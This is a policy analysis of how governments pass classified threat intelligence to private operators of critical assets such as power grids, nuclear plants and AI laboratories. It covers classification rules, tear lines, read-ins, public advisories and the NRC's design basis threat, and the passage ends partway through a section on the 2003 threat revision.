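# How governments share classified threat intelligence with private operators of critical assets

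## What operators need to know about their attackers, and who knows it

Threat intelligence is information about people who might mount an attack: who they are, what they can do and what they are planning. Governments gather much of it in secret, from informants, intercepted messages and allied services, and then classify it so that only approved people may read it. But private companies, known as operators, run many of the things that a hostile state would most like to damage or rob, including nuclear power stations, electricity grids and the laboratories that train the most advanced AI models. An operator hires its own guards, buys its own locks and decides how its computer networks connect, but it lacks the best evidence about its attackers because it cannot tap an embassy's telephones or recruit an informant in a foreign spy agency.

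The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, made up mostly of senior executives, advises the US president. After more than 200 interviews, it concluded in *Intelligence Information Sharing* (2012) that the most valuable threat information companies receive originates in government, but that companies generally do not receive what they need. Apart from threats to a specific site, most of what they received described past events. Security chiefs wanted to hear about emerging threats, modes of attack and possible countermeasures, including details such as which vehicles terrorists had used and how they had picked their point of entry. The council made a similar complaint nine years later, telling the incoming president that companies could not win alone against state cyber forces with budgets in the billions, and that intelligence reached them too slowly to prevent the worst attacks (National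 Infrastructure Advisory Council, 2021).

These views come from people who would receive the intelligence, so their request for more is unsurprising. Their own interviews also gave reason to doubt that the government has all the answers and is withholding them. The council's 2012 list of misunderstandings included the companies' belief that intelligence agencies know far more than they share. Managers in the chemical industry said that the press had already reported some of what they heard in classified briefings, and that the briefers often did not know the industry well enough to pick out what mattered.

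Defenders need to understand their own systems as well as their attackers. In 2021 the council observed that government data on cyber threats often lacked the context to show how an attack would affect a real industrial system, which could lead officials to overrate or underrate a threat. For example, an analyst can conclude little from a foreign agency's interest in one model of switch without knowing which substations depend on it. The council recommended a command center where company analysts with security clearances, starting with those from energy, finance and communications firms, would work beside government analysts around the clock.

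### Capability assessments, warnings and indicators

The term "threat intelligence" covers capability assessments, warnings and indicators, which inform different decisions. A capability assessment is a judgement of what an adversary can do: how many people it can send, with what skills, tools, money and inside help, and how long it will wait. A warning is a report that a particular attack or campaign is under way or expected. An indicator is a technical trace, such as a network address or a file signature, that a defender can use to recognise an attack.

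A government might tell the team that maintains an electricity company's networks that a certain foreign agency writes its own intrusion tools, can bribe or plant an employee, and will wait inside a network for a year before acting. This capability assessment affects how the team builds its systems, including whether the machines that control the substations should have any connection to the office network and whether one administrator should be able to change the controls alone. Such decisions take years and a lot of money to carry out, and the assessment stays accurate for roughly as long because spy agencies gain and lose abilities slowly.

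Now suppose a message arrives that the same agency has begun breaking into electricity companies through one brand of remote-access software. The team acts on this warning the same day, without redesigning its systems. It patches the software or switches it off, calls people back from leave and reads the logs more closely. In a month or two the campaign may be over and the warning worthless. If the message includes indicators, such as the network addresses the intruders are using, the team loads them into the firewall and searches its old logs for them.

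How long an indicator lasts depends on how hard it is for the attacker to change. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) ranks indicators by this measure. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a body that develops technical standards for the internet, published the document for information and not as a standard, and its authors include staff of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Hashes, short codes that a computer derives from the contents of a file, rank lowest. If an attacker recompiles a program, its hash changes and the old one no longer detects it. Network addresses and domain names are somewhat harder to replace, and tools are harder still. An attacker's whole way of working is the hardest to change, but also the hardest for defenders to discover. In January 2023 one open exchange for such data listed about 5.4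 million hashes of a common type, compared with 631 groups identifiable by their combination of methods.

Paine and colleagues think short-lived indicators can still be useful. Attackers do not always change them, and a small manufacturer with few or no security specialists can block a list of known bad addresses. But an address is of little use to a defender without information on who used it, when and for what.

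### The attacker assumption

One way to decide how strong a defence should be is to write down the strongest attacker it must withstand. This statement is the operator's attacker assumption. An invented example is four outsiders with professional training, a budget of several million dollars, help from one employee with ordinary access, and a willingness to spend eighteen months on the attack. The operator either accepts the risk from any stronger attacker or leaves it to the state.

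Operators can learn which attacks their defenses must withstand only from a capability assessment. A warning concerns one attack, but walls and networks must also withstand attacks that nobody detects in advance. A month without warnings may mean only that a plot has gone unnoticed. An indicator is evidence of something an attacker once used, but the attacker could use something more powerful next.

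Paine and colleagues describe a set of 21 indicators that the National Cyber Security Centre and its industry partners compiled for APT33, a hacking group that security companies judge to be state-sponsored. The set consisted of nine hashes and email subject lines, five network addresses and seven domain names. A company that blocked all of them would have been safer against that campaign. But the group's techniques were fairly unsophisticated for a state-sponsored group, so a company that used them to judge the state's capability would probably have prepared for too weak an attacker. Past attacks feed into capability assessments, but they show only the minimum an attacker can do, and an attacker assumption should be based on an estimate of the maximum.

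The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's civilian reactors, sets defence requirements separately from sending warnings. Its web page *Threat Assessment*, last updated in March 2020, describes how staff use intelligence on potential adversaries' capabilities to decide "how much physical protection is enough". The NRC then sets the design basis threat, the assumed attacker that each plant must show it can defeat. An on-call team sends threat advisories to selected plants when something significant turns up. Staff review the intelligence against the design basis threat every twelve months and notify the commissioners at once if new information casts doubt on it. Capability assessments therefore also go out of date, though far more slowly than lists of addresses.

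It may seem odd to design against an attacker whose arrival nobody can put a probability on. Engineers who build against floods start from records of past floods, and multiply the chance of each by the damage it would do. For a deliberate attack the sum looks like this:

chance of a successful attack = chance that the attacker tries × chance that the defence fails if the attacker tries

An operator can study the second factor, the chance that an attack succeeds, by hiring people to play the attacker and seeing how far they get. The first factor, the chance that an attack is attempted, is much harder to estimate because attacks by states on reactors or AI laboratories are too rare, and too often secret, to yield a frequency. Attackers, unlike floods, also respond to defences. A better fence makes an attempt at that fence less likely and an attempt somewhere else more likely, so the probabilities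 change as the operator acts on them. Naming an attacker allows the operator to set the first factor aside and work on the second.

Under this method, choosing which attacker to plan for involves a judgement of likelihood. A planner who specifies "four outsiders" rather than "forty" has decided that forty are too improbable, too expensive to stop, or a matter for the army. The NRC describes its statement on sabotage as a "reasonable hypothetical threat", and much depends on what counts as reasonable. Assuming too weak an attacker gives false comfort, because passing every test against it doesn't show that a site could stop a stronger one, while assuming too strong an attacker wastes money and slows the work. Good evidence of attackers' capabilities is the main thing that keeps the choice from being arbitrary.

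### Why the evidence is secret

In the United States, *Executive Order 13526* (White House, 2009) lets officials classify information only if they judge that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage. Information is classified as Confidential if disclosure could cause damage, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. The level does not depend on how useful the information would be to a company about to be attacked.

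Governments classify some information to protect intelligence sources and methods, such as an informant, a tapped cable or a broken cipher. The details that make a report useful to an operator can also reveal how the government obtained it. For example, an electricity company would want to know that a foreign agency has acquired the drawings of a particular control unit. That fact is probably harmless in itself, but if only five people in the agency know about the drawings, its security office would know which five people to investigate if the report leaked.

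A capability assessment should expose sources less than a warning does, because it is a general judgement that rests on many reports and points to none in particular. This protection is only partial. The same White House order lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something that no single item does, and a careful assessment of an adversary is often such a collection. Incentives also encourage caution. In 2012 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council thought that the possible penalties for sharing inside the intelligence agencies might often outweigh the likely rewards.

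To read classified information, a person must hold a security clearance, meaning that an agency has found them eligible, and must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know. As the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) explains, a clearance does not by itself give access to any particular document. People cannot apply for a clearance themselves, because a federal agency has to sponsor them. Material on intelligence sources and methods is often also classed as Sensitive Compartmented Information, which has stricter eligibility standards.

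Need-to-know is the rule that a cleared person sees only the information that a particular task requires. The cleared security chief of a power company cannot search classified files for anything relevant to power companies. An official must first decide that she needs a given report, and that official may have little idea how her company works. In an emergency, the order allows the head of an agency to authorise disclosure to people without clearances to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. This exception helps with urgent warnings but does little for a company planning its defences for the next ten years.

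### The routes to operators, and the position of AI developers

Governments use four main routes to get some of this knowledge to operators. In the nuclear industry, the regulator puts the details of its attacker specification into Safeguards Information, a category of unclassified but legally protected information on the security of nuclear plants and materials. In other industries, agencies clear selected employees and brief them. Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), which the companies in an industry run, collect threat information and distribute it among their members. Agencies also publish public advisories, which attackers can read too, and this limits what the agencies can include. In September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, three US agencies named six Chinese companies that they accused of copying the abilities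 of American AI models by distillation, which trains one model on the answers of another. The advisory included indicators, a description of the companies' methods and recommended countermeasures.

That advisory dealt with outsiders who send a model many questions. A spy agency might prefer to steal the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, which anyone with enough computing power can use to run the model. AI developers are worried about spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report, which cites a person familiar with each company's plans, that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited intelligence veterans to watch for risks among its own staff. Anthropic has also told investors that people using false identities have applied for jobs there and that it expects more of them.

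Hiring former intelligence officials brings in experience of how spy agencies work, but not current intelligence. Officials who leave an agency may not take classified information with them, and what they remember stays classified. The government's classified work on AI has so far focused on what the models can do rather than on what foreign agencies could do to the companies that make them. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, the president told agencies to build a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks.

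An AI developer may be able to make realistic assumptions about state spies without access to classified assessments, but much depends on what those assessments would add to public material. That material includes a scale of five attacker levels from the research organisation RAND, which runs from amateurs to the best-resourced state operations. If the classified evidence would only supply names and dates for an attacker the public evidence already describes well enough, a developer can do without it. If it would show that some agency has more skill, patience or insiders than outsiders suppose, a developer working from public sources may be building the wrong defence, and may not find out until its model weights have been stolen.

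## Deciding what to share and in what form

When an intelligence agency holds an assessment that would change how a private company defends itself, the agency must first establish that it is allowed to release the information. It must then weigh what an adversary could work out from the release against what the company could do with the information. The agency nearly always shares a cut-down version of the assessment.

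An invented assessment can illustrate what an agency cuts before sharing intelligence. The agency has concluded that the intelligence service of Norland, a fictional country, recruited six employees of foreign energy and technology companies in four years. Norland's officers pose as consultants who pay for interviews. They look for contractors' staff who have administrator rights and debts, pay them between $50,000 and $300,000, and wait nine to fourteen months before asking for anything secret. At two companies they recruited a pair of colleagues from the same team, so that one could approve what the other had requested. About forty officers do this work. The agency learned most of this from one of them and checked the payments against bank messages it had intercepted.

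### Who may authorise release

In the United States, the agency that produced a piece of intelligence, called the originator, largely decides who else may have it. Under *ICD 710*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, originators choose the classification markings and must use the lowest appropriate level. Another department that wants to pass a report to companies has to ask the originator.

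The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is responsible for informing companies about threats, but it does not collect intelligence the way the spy agencies do, so most of the important reports belong to other agencies. In 2012 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council concluded that this gave DHS responsibility without authority. DHS officials were also often unsure what they could share, so they tended to say nothing.

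The Homeland Security Act of 2002 required the president to set up procedures for sharing homeland security information, classified and unclassified, and the council found that DHS had clear authority to share it with companies. In practice, though, each disclosure still depended on the originator's consent. In Canada, Bill C-70, passed in 2024, amended the CSIS Act to widen the Canadian Security Intelligence Service's power to disclose information to people outside the federal government, but the service must still judge whether a particular disclosure is worth the risk.

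A separate US rule that protects the privacy of American citizens and companies can keep a warning from reaching the company it concerns. Agencies may hide, or mask, the names of Americans in foreign intelligence reports, and other agencies must follow a set procedure to see them. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives an example from transportation security officials. They said they had classified reports about attacks on transport companies but had trouble getting the names unmasked, and without the names they could not tell the companies.

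### What each detail costs

Sharing some details in the Norland assessment would seriously harm the agency without helping operators. No company would change its defences because it knew that forty officers do the recruiting, but if the figure leaked, Norland would learn that someone had counted its recruiters.

Revealing the false consultancies would do the agency much less harm. Everyone Norland has approached already knows about them, and any employee can act on the warning by refusing the interview. However, Norland may stop using them once it reads the warning, and the agency would then lose an easy way to follow Norland's officers. Revealing the payments and the long wait would do an intermediate amount of harm. The agency can describe them vaguely, as "large sums" and "about a year", and leave out little that a personnel department would use.

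It is difficult to decide whether to share the detail about the pairs of colleagues. Many companies require a second employee to approve each copy of a sensitive file, and the assessment implies that this would not stop Norland if the approver came from the same team. But so few people in Norland's service know about both pairs that a leak would point to the informant. The agency has to weigh his safety, and everything he might still report, against thefts at companies that might not act on a warning.

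### Five forms of release

A full classified briefing keeps nearly all the detail and lets the company ask questions. For example, CIPAC's *Cross-Sector Classified Intelligence Forum Working Group Agenda* (2024) sets aside three hours on one day in November 2024 for material from the National Counterterrorism Center, DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and two other centers. CIPAC was the advisory council under which officials and companies could talk without having to publish the discussion, until DHS terminated it in March 2025.

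Classified briefings carry a low risk of leaks because the audience is small, known and vetted, but they also reach few people. Officials at the Department of Transportation told GAO that only companies with cleared staff could attend some briefings. Attendees cannot repeat what they heard to the uncleared colleagues who run the network or do the hiring. Oil and gas companies told the advisory council in 2012 that this severely limited their preparations. Briefings are also slow because people have to travel to a secure room; the oil and gas briefings normally took place in Washington or Houston. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Sharing Classified Cyber Threat Information With the Private Sector* (2018) proposed a classified computer network to reach the most important companies instead.

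A one-time read-in allows a person without a clearance to hear specified classified information once. The Congressional Research Service lists several exceptions to the usual clearance rules. For example, security staff can grant temporary access before a background investigation is complete, and the Director of National Intelligence or a deputy can make exceptions for the most closely held intelligence after finding that the risk is manageable.

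After Russian military hackers knocked much of Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network offline at the start of the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, US officials used read-ins, which are one-time permissions to receive classified information, to brief a "significant number" of members of the space industry's information sharing center on the threat to other satellite operators (Via Satellite, 2022). By mid-May, less than three months after the attack, the organisers were describing the briefing in public. KUNC's *Cyber Briefings Scare the Bejeezus Out of CEOs* (2012), a public radio report, describes a programme set up at the end of 2008 that brought technology and defence executives to Washington two or three times a year on one-day, top-secret clearances, so the organisers were not quite right to call the 2022 briefing unprecedented.

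A read-in therefore reaches people with the power to spend money, and does so quickly when officials want it to. The agency takes a larger risk with each listener because it knows less about them. Listeners leave with only what they can remember and have no right to later updates. The audience can also be too narrow for the threat. Researchers at Sentinel Labs found that the malware used against Viasat was generic and reusable, so its possible victims included far more than the satellite companies in the room. At a conference panel about the briefing, Ericsson's cybersecurity director objected that "if it's classified, it isn't sharing."

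A tear line is a mark in a classified report. Below it, the agency writes a version that it can share at a lower classification or with fewer restrictions. The term can also mean that version itself. ODNI's September 2012 directive, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, requires the version to give the substance of the report without identifying sources or methods, and to stay consistent with the original. The directive is still listed in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*.

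Under the directive, reports that contain threat information should generally come with a tear line. If one doesn't, another agency can ask for it. The originator generally has seven days to answer a routine request, and 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to Americans or to critical infrastructure. The requesting agency may suggest wording for a particular reader, such as a power company, but the originator must approve it. An originator that refuses a request must give a reason, and the dispute can go up to the head of the agency and then to the Director of National Intelligence. For unevaluated reports that identify a particular American target, place or method of attack, the tear line must be unclassified and must indicate how credible the source is.

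On paper, an unclassified extract is the best compromise of the five, since it can reach thousands of companies within a day. But originators may leave out information from sensitive foreign partners, sensitive compartmented information and counterintelligence information. An assessment of how Norland recruits insiders is counterintelligence almost by definition, so the agency could leave out exactly what an operator needs. The appeal procedure doesn't help companies much, because it serves agencies that have seen the report or know of it, and a company can't ask for an extract from a report it has never heard of.

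An agency can declassify an extract and still restrict who can read it. The National Intelligence University (2024) favours releasing declassified intelligence through vetted channels such as the Domestic Security Alliance Council, an FBI body for large companies. A public advisory also reaches small manufacturers that have no cleared staff and belong to no council, but agencies have to leave out whatever they don't want the attacker to read, as they must have done with the 2026 advisory on AI distillation. Publishing an advisory takes minutes once the arguments over its wording are settled.

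Sometimes an agency can tell operators what to do but not why. Kevin Coggins, a board member of the space industry's center, compared this to a neighbourhood watch whose best-placed members may tell you to fit a better lock but not what they have seen. When a regulator makes such advice compulsory, every company under the rule has to comply, including those that would have ignored an advisory. Officials who have read the assessment write the rule without disclosing the intelligence behind it, so operators need no clearance to follow it.

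Some rules take much longer to issue than others. Congress gave CISA 42 months to finish a rule on reporting cyber incidents, while the Transportation Security Administration imposed reporting duties on pipelines, surface transport and aviation between May and December 2021. An adversary who reads an unusual requirement may also guess what intelligence prompted it, so the nuclear regulator keeps the details of its attacker specification in Safeguards Information.

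Companies tend to resist requirements when they cannot see the reason for them. The Biden administration tried to avoid this by briefing executives first. According to CyberScoop's *White House to give aviation executives classified cyberthreat briefing*, pipeline executives came to the White House in three groups because the industry was so large, and new federal guidelines for pipelines followed. Briefings for rail and aviation came next. Anne Neuberger, the president's deputy adviser on cyber security, hoped for a "reasonable compromise once everyone is working off the same intelligence", according to Industrial Cyber's *Biden administration plans classified cybersecurity briefings with executives from aviation sector*.

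Governments can also build classified intelligence into a security service that protects companies without showing them the intelligence. CISA's voluntary Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, for example, compared activity on companies' networks with classified and unclassified indicators. But GAO found that only about 15 entities were taking part in October 2022. CISA had stopped adding classified indicators during the pandemic and planned to close the service in fiscal year 2024.

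### The Norland assessment in five versions

Here is how the agency might put its assessment into each form.

| Form | What the operator receives | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full classified briefing | The cleared security chief hears everything except how the agency knows it. | The source, and so any independent way to judge the evidence; the freedom to explain new measures to uncleared colleagues. |
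| One-time read-in | The chief executive and the head of personnel, neither of them cleared, hear the same account for an hour. | All of the above, plus a written record, later corrections and the chance to come back with questions. |
| Tear line | "Norland's intelligence service recruits contractors' staff at energy and technology companies. Its officers pose as consultants and may wait about a year before asking for secrets." | The pairs of colleagues, the payments, the interest in debts and the number of cases. |
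| Public advisory | "Foreign intelligence services use false consulting offers to recruit employees. Report any offer to pay you for an interview about your work." | All that the tear line loses, plus Norland's name, the kind of employee it wants and the long wait. |
| Requirement | "Two people from different teams must approve any bulk copying of sensitive files." | Every fact and every reason; any means of telling whether a cheaper measure would do, or whether the rule is out of date. |

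The requirement contains no intelligence that an employee could repeat, yet it is the only unclassified version that protects the company against pairs of insiders. A company working from the tear line would reasonably plan for one insider, and might then accept two approvers who share an office. A longer, more informative document can therefore leave an operator with a weaker defence than a one-line rule.

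An unclassified rule works only if the regulator that writes it understands the operator's systems. The rule does nothing if the company's files leave through an automated backup that nobody approves, and the security chief who knows about the backup doesn't know why it matters. The regulator can reduce this risk by also briefing one person with a security clearance at each company, who can then notice what the rule fails to cover. Such a rule is the most protective unclassified way to share the intelligence, but it isn't available to industries without a regulator of this kind.

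### What operators say they can use

The advisory council's 2012 study is still the fullest account of what companies want. Besides the interviews, it includes case studies of banking and finance, chemicals, commercial facilities, healthcare, and oil and natural gas. Security managers repeatedly asked for something plainer than a classified briefing. Oil and gas companies wanted agencies to hand out an unclassified version at the briefing, because many of the people who had to act had no clearance. The council agreed that unclassified information was sometimes far more useful than classified information.

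Companies also wanted fragments of intelligence. Agencies prefer to distribute finished reports and often discard fragments that don't fit, but one that an analyst finds meaningless may be very important to someone who runs a refinery. DHS was then trying two ways to bring industry knowledge into decisions about what to cut. In one, cleared company representatives looked through raw intelligence and advised on what was relevant, what form it should take and who should get it. In the other, they could visit a classified reading room and judge the material for themselves.

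However, an unclassified version must still be useful after sensitive details are removed. The council collected about 80 comments, from 35 interviews, on the online network that DHS used to send information to companies. Opinions differed, but critics thought the material was too broad and too heavily sanitised to help them manage risks, and that it often arrived too late. Operators want documents they can share with colleagues, but they also want the details that must be removed before those documents can be shared.

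GAO looked at the question again in 2023, for cyber threats only. It interviewed officials from 14 federal agencies and representatives of seven other bodies (two information sharing centers, four industry councils and a council of state and local governments). It asked open-ended questions about what helped and hindered sharing, and counted the answers. Together, the agencies used 11 methods of sharing, and all 14 gave briefings and issued written threat reports. Even so, 13 of the 21 bodies named limited sharing of classified or sensitive information as an obstacle, the same number that named a shortage of money and staff. Ten complained of late information, and nine of information that companies couldn't act on.

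GAO's figures are not enough to show that classification has become a bigger problem since 2012, when the advisory council did not find the classification system to be a central issue and put more blame on the low priority that agencies gave to companies. Of the 13 bodies that complained to GAO about classified information, nine were federal agencies and four were among the seven outside government, and a count of who mentioned a problem doesn't measure how bad it was. GAO also spoke to representative bodies, whereas the council interviewed security directors individually. Both studies found that companies get plenty of material but too little that they can use.

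Officials have since changed the arrangements for sharing intelligence more than the rules. The White House's 2023 plan for its cyber security strategy gave ODNI until June 2024 to review how agencies share cyber intelligence with operators, and to consider whether more company staff need clearances. In July 2026 ExecutiveGov reported that CISA had set up a framework called ANCHOR-CI, with four types of council, to expand information sharing. Neither step by itself removes the originating agency's power to decide what is released.

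### Late, or no better than the news

Companies often told the advisory council that they could get the same information faster from CNN. In one case reported to GAO, attackers tried to steal election officials' passwords in October 2021 by sending them false invoices, but the FBI did not issue its notice about the campaign until March 2022. An industry council told GAO that the notice would have been more useful at the time of the attacks. The 24-hour deadline for urgent tear lines does not prevent such delays, because it limits only how long one agency can take to reply after another makes a request.

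Still, agencies have sometimes shared information quickly. In December 2021 attackers began exploiting Log4Shell, a flaw in software that many programs use. Government members of a joint center that CISA had opened a few months earlier gathered indicators from operators and passed them on while the flaw was still new. They could move quickly because the information came largely from victims and none of it from informants or intercepts.

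Intelligence released slowly can still be useful if it describes how attackers work. From November 2021 to January 2022 CISA helped a defence company deal with a skilled intruder in its network, and the following October it published the intruder's methods along with ways to detect and block them. A list of network addresses would have been of little use after nine months, but the delay matters much less for a description of methods. The advisories that US and allied agencies issued in 2023 and 2024 on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, were useful for a similar reason. The group relied heavily on legitimate tools already in its victims' networks, so defenders needed a description of its behaviour more than a list of files to block.

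The Viasat briefing is a test of whether classified information adds anything to press reports, because the attack itself was already public. Erin Miller, the director of the space industry's center, told Via Satellite that there had been several attacks on space systems that year, but declined to give details because they were classified. She implied that the executives had heard about unreported incidents. Miller's organisation had helped to arrange the briefing, so she had an interest in its success, but her account is at least specific.

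These cases suggest that the complaint is mostly fair about warnings and indicators, but less fair about assessments of capability. A newspaper can report that an attack has happened nearly as well as an agency can, and usually sooner, but it is much less likely to discover that a foreign intelligence service recruits employees in pairs.

The government has not been measuring whether any of these releases stopped an attack. GAO found that the 2023 plan included eight initiatives on sharing cyber threat information but no measures of their results. It recommended that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates the strategy, add such measures. The office accepted the finding but rejected the recommendation.

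## Turning intelligence into an attacker that nuclear plants must stop

According to GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), Department of Homeland Security officials described nuclear power as one of the few industries in which the federal government can regulate the security of private sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses this power to define the attacker that plants must be able to stop. Each plant plans its own defense, which the NRC approves and then tests with a mock attack force.

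This division of labour makes sense because plant staff know which pumps and doors matter, and the NRC's analysts know what terrorists have managed to do elsewhere. But the plants can only prepare for the attacker the NRC describes, and the companies that pay for the defences have had a say in that description.

### From intelligence reports to a security plan

The NRC collects no intelligence of its own. Its analysts read reports and secure databases that other agencies supply and keep in routine contact with the FBI, the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Department of Energy. They look for mentions of nuclear plants and for abilities that terrorists have acquired and might use against one. GAO found that intelligence specific to nuclear plants was very limited. Most of the work is therefore judging whether an event elsewhere, such as Chechen rebels' seizure of a Moscow theatre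 in 2002, is relevant to a possible attack on an American reactor.

The analysts reported to the commissioners twice a year when GAO studied the process, and now report once a year. These reports can recommend a change to the design basis threat. The five commissioners who head the NRC decide by majority vote. If they approve a change, each plant must write a new security plan that describes its layout, its minimum number of guards and its response to each kind of attack in the design basis threat. The NRC reviews the plan, and its inspectors check every year that the plant is following it.

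The commissioners have made few large changes to the threat. It has been in federal regulations since 1979, according to the NRC's published answers to common questions. The NRC added a vehicle bomb after the bombing of the World Trade Center and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear site, both in 1993. Ten years later, in response to the September 11, 2001 attacks, it raised the number of attackers, added weapons and enlarged the bomb. Plants had a year to write new plans and six more months to carry them out.

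The four sites GAO visited had installed a second ring of barriers outside the first, using steel-reinforced concrete blocks or boulders of up to seven tons, to keep the larger bomb at a safe distance. They had also hired guards and added cameras, fences and bullet-resistant posts to deal with more attackers. One site with plenty of open land put alarms far out so its guards could spot intruders early. Another placed guards at choke points inside the plant, partly because posts on one side of the site could have exposed them to higher radiation. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, put the cost of all security improvements since September 2001 at more than $1.2 billion by June 2004.

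### What the public text gives away

The NRC has two design basis threats. The first is radiological sabotage, an attack that releases radiation by damaging a plant or its spent fuel. It applies to power reactors and to the few fuel plants that handle large amounts of material usable in a nuclear weapon. The second is theft of that material, and it applies only to the fuel plants. Spent reactor fuel is too large, hot and radioactive to attract many thieves.

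The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* gives the public version of both threats. Its attackers may come as one group through one entry point, as several groups through several, or as separate individuals. They have military training, are willing to kill or be killed, and know which equipment to destroy. They carry automatic weapons with silencers, explosives and incapacitating agents, and may arrive by land or water. Someone inside the plant may give them information, disable the alarms or join in the violence. The section also lists an internal threat, vehicle bombs on land and on water, and "a cyber attack", which it doesn't describe further.

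An attacker who read this text would learn which kinds of attack a plant prepares for, but not how large an attack it can withstand. The text leaves out the number of attackers, the size of their bombs, their specific weapons and the weight each person can carry. The NRC puts these details in *adversary characteristics documents*, which contain classified information or Safeguards Information.

The public text also leaves out most of the difference between the two threats. The two lists of attributes are nearly identical, but GAO reported that the NRC sets a stricter threat for sites holding weapons material than for power plants. Enough stolen material for a bomb could do far more harm than a damaged reactor. Thieves also have to fight their way out after getting in, which saboteurs who are ready to die don't need to do.

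The NRC's treatment of the Catawba nuclear plant in South Carolina shows how it decides which threat applies. In 2005 the plant received permission to test four fuel assemblies containing enough plutonium to count formally as weapons material. The NRC exempted it from several anti-theft requirements because each assembly was over 12 feet long, weighed about 1,500 pounds and was less than six percent plutonium. A thief would have needed a lot of the fuel and an elaborate process to extract anything useful.

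NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the rule that produced most of the current text, made the public description vaguer about the size of the attacking force. It removed the phrases "several persons" and "small group", and no longer implied that there was only one insider. It also changed "up to and including" to "including" in the passage on weapons, which removed an implied upper limit.

The NRC regards the adversary characteristics documents as guidance on how to comply, so it can revise them in response to new intelligence without a public rulemaking, provided that the changes stay within the scope of the regulation's public text. But that text gives no number of attackers, so a wide range of numbers would fit it. Some commenters called this arrangement secret rulemaking. The industry also objected, and asked the NRC to incorporate the documents into the rule so that companies could comment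 on changes. The NRC replied that the public text contained everything that plants were legally bound to do, and that members of the public could argue about the number of attackers and their weapons without seeing the secret details. It agreed that future changes to the documents would need a documented evaluation.

The reply is correct about the law, but a plant can't work out from the public text alone how many guards to hire. The secret documents therefore determine much of the rule's cost and of the protection it provides.

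### What a private guard force can be asked to stop

The threat that plants must now defend against began as an emergency measure. The NRC's staff finished assessments of terrorist methods in October and November 2002, sent a draft description of the threat to the industry, other agencies and the affected states in January 2003, and gave the commissioners a final proposal in April. On April 29 the Commission ordered existing plants to defend against the new threat. In July 2004 a citizens' group called the Committee to Bridge the Gap petitioned for a stronger one. Congress then passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which required the NRC to write a rule and to consider twelve factors, including suicide attacks, large coordinated teams, and attacks from the air and water. The NRC proposed a rule that November, received 919 comments, and published the final version in March 2007. The rule largely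 made the orders permanent and explicitly included cyber attack.

Several commenters wanted plants to prepare for 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on September 11. The NRC answered that official accounts differed on whether that day's events were one attack or four. A government terrorism report described four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI counted a single act by four teams. The NRC had instead studied group sizes in hundreds of terrorist attacks, including the few very large ones, and compared the results with attacks on protected sites and with terrorist training manuals.

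Besides the size of past attacks, the NRC considers what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to stop, and it says the public rule describes the largest adversary that meets this test. Guards may generally carry only weapons available to civilians. Congress had recently allowed the Commission to authorise stronger ones, but the most powerful are still reserved for the military and the police. The NRC thought it unreasonable to set a threat that guards could defeat only with weapons they are not allowed to have. For a similar reason, the commissioners had said in 2003 that a plant need not destroy the attacking force, since that might require offensive tactics that the law forbids private guards to use. A plant meets the requirement if it keeps the attackers from disabling its vital equipment.

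The NRC gave the same reason for leaving aircraft attacks out of the threat. To stop an airliner in flight, a company would need anti-aircraft missiles and would have very little time to identify the aircraft as hostile and get permission to fire. A missile could also harm people living nearby. The NRC therefore left air defence to the military and to the agencies that oversee aviation.

However, about 820 of the comments supported a defence without missiles, a shield of steel beams and cables around each plant. The idea, known as "beamhenge", came from the 2004 petition. The limits on guards' weapons don't rule out a passive barrier, but the NRC rejected it because it considered the existing measures for limiting damage sufficient. Since 2002 it had required plants to prepare ways of cooling the reactor and the spent fuel after losing large parts of the site to fire or explosion. Engineering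 studies of a limited number of plants had also found that an airliner was unlikely to both damage the reactor core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health.

Since 1967 a separate regulation has also said that plants need not defend against an "enemy of the United States". According to NRC officials, the worry at the time was that Cuba might attack a plant in Florida. The industry has used this regulation to argue against adding certain weapons to the design basis threat. In 2007 the NRC said that the regulation and the design basis threat are distinct, because the latter describes what attackers can do, regardless of their nationality or sponsor. On this view, a plant could be expected to stop a small team sent by a foreign government but not a terrorist group with heavier weapons.

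Some commenters suspected that "reasonable" meant affordable. A 1987 court decision bars the NRC from considering cost when it decides what protection is adequate, and the NRC said it had not done so in the rule. But it added that the relative costs of different ways of complying could affect the secret guidance. That guidance contains the numbers and the list of weapons, so cost might affect those details even if it had no effect on the public text.

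The NRC also refused to draw a firm line between the plants' duties and the government's, because it thought doing so was neither possible nor desirable. It expected guards to keep resisting a stronger attack, though less and less effectively, while outside forces responded. This is a sensible emergency plan, but it does not ensure that anyone has prepared to stop an attack somewhat larger than the one in the secret documents.

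### How the 2003 threat changed after industry comment

GAO's 2006 study is the best public record of how the NRC uses intelligence to decide what kind of attacker nuclear plants must be able to stop. GAO compared successive drafts of the threat description, read the commissioners' votes and interviewed three of the four commissioners who had decided on the 2003 version. It found the process generally logical and well defined.

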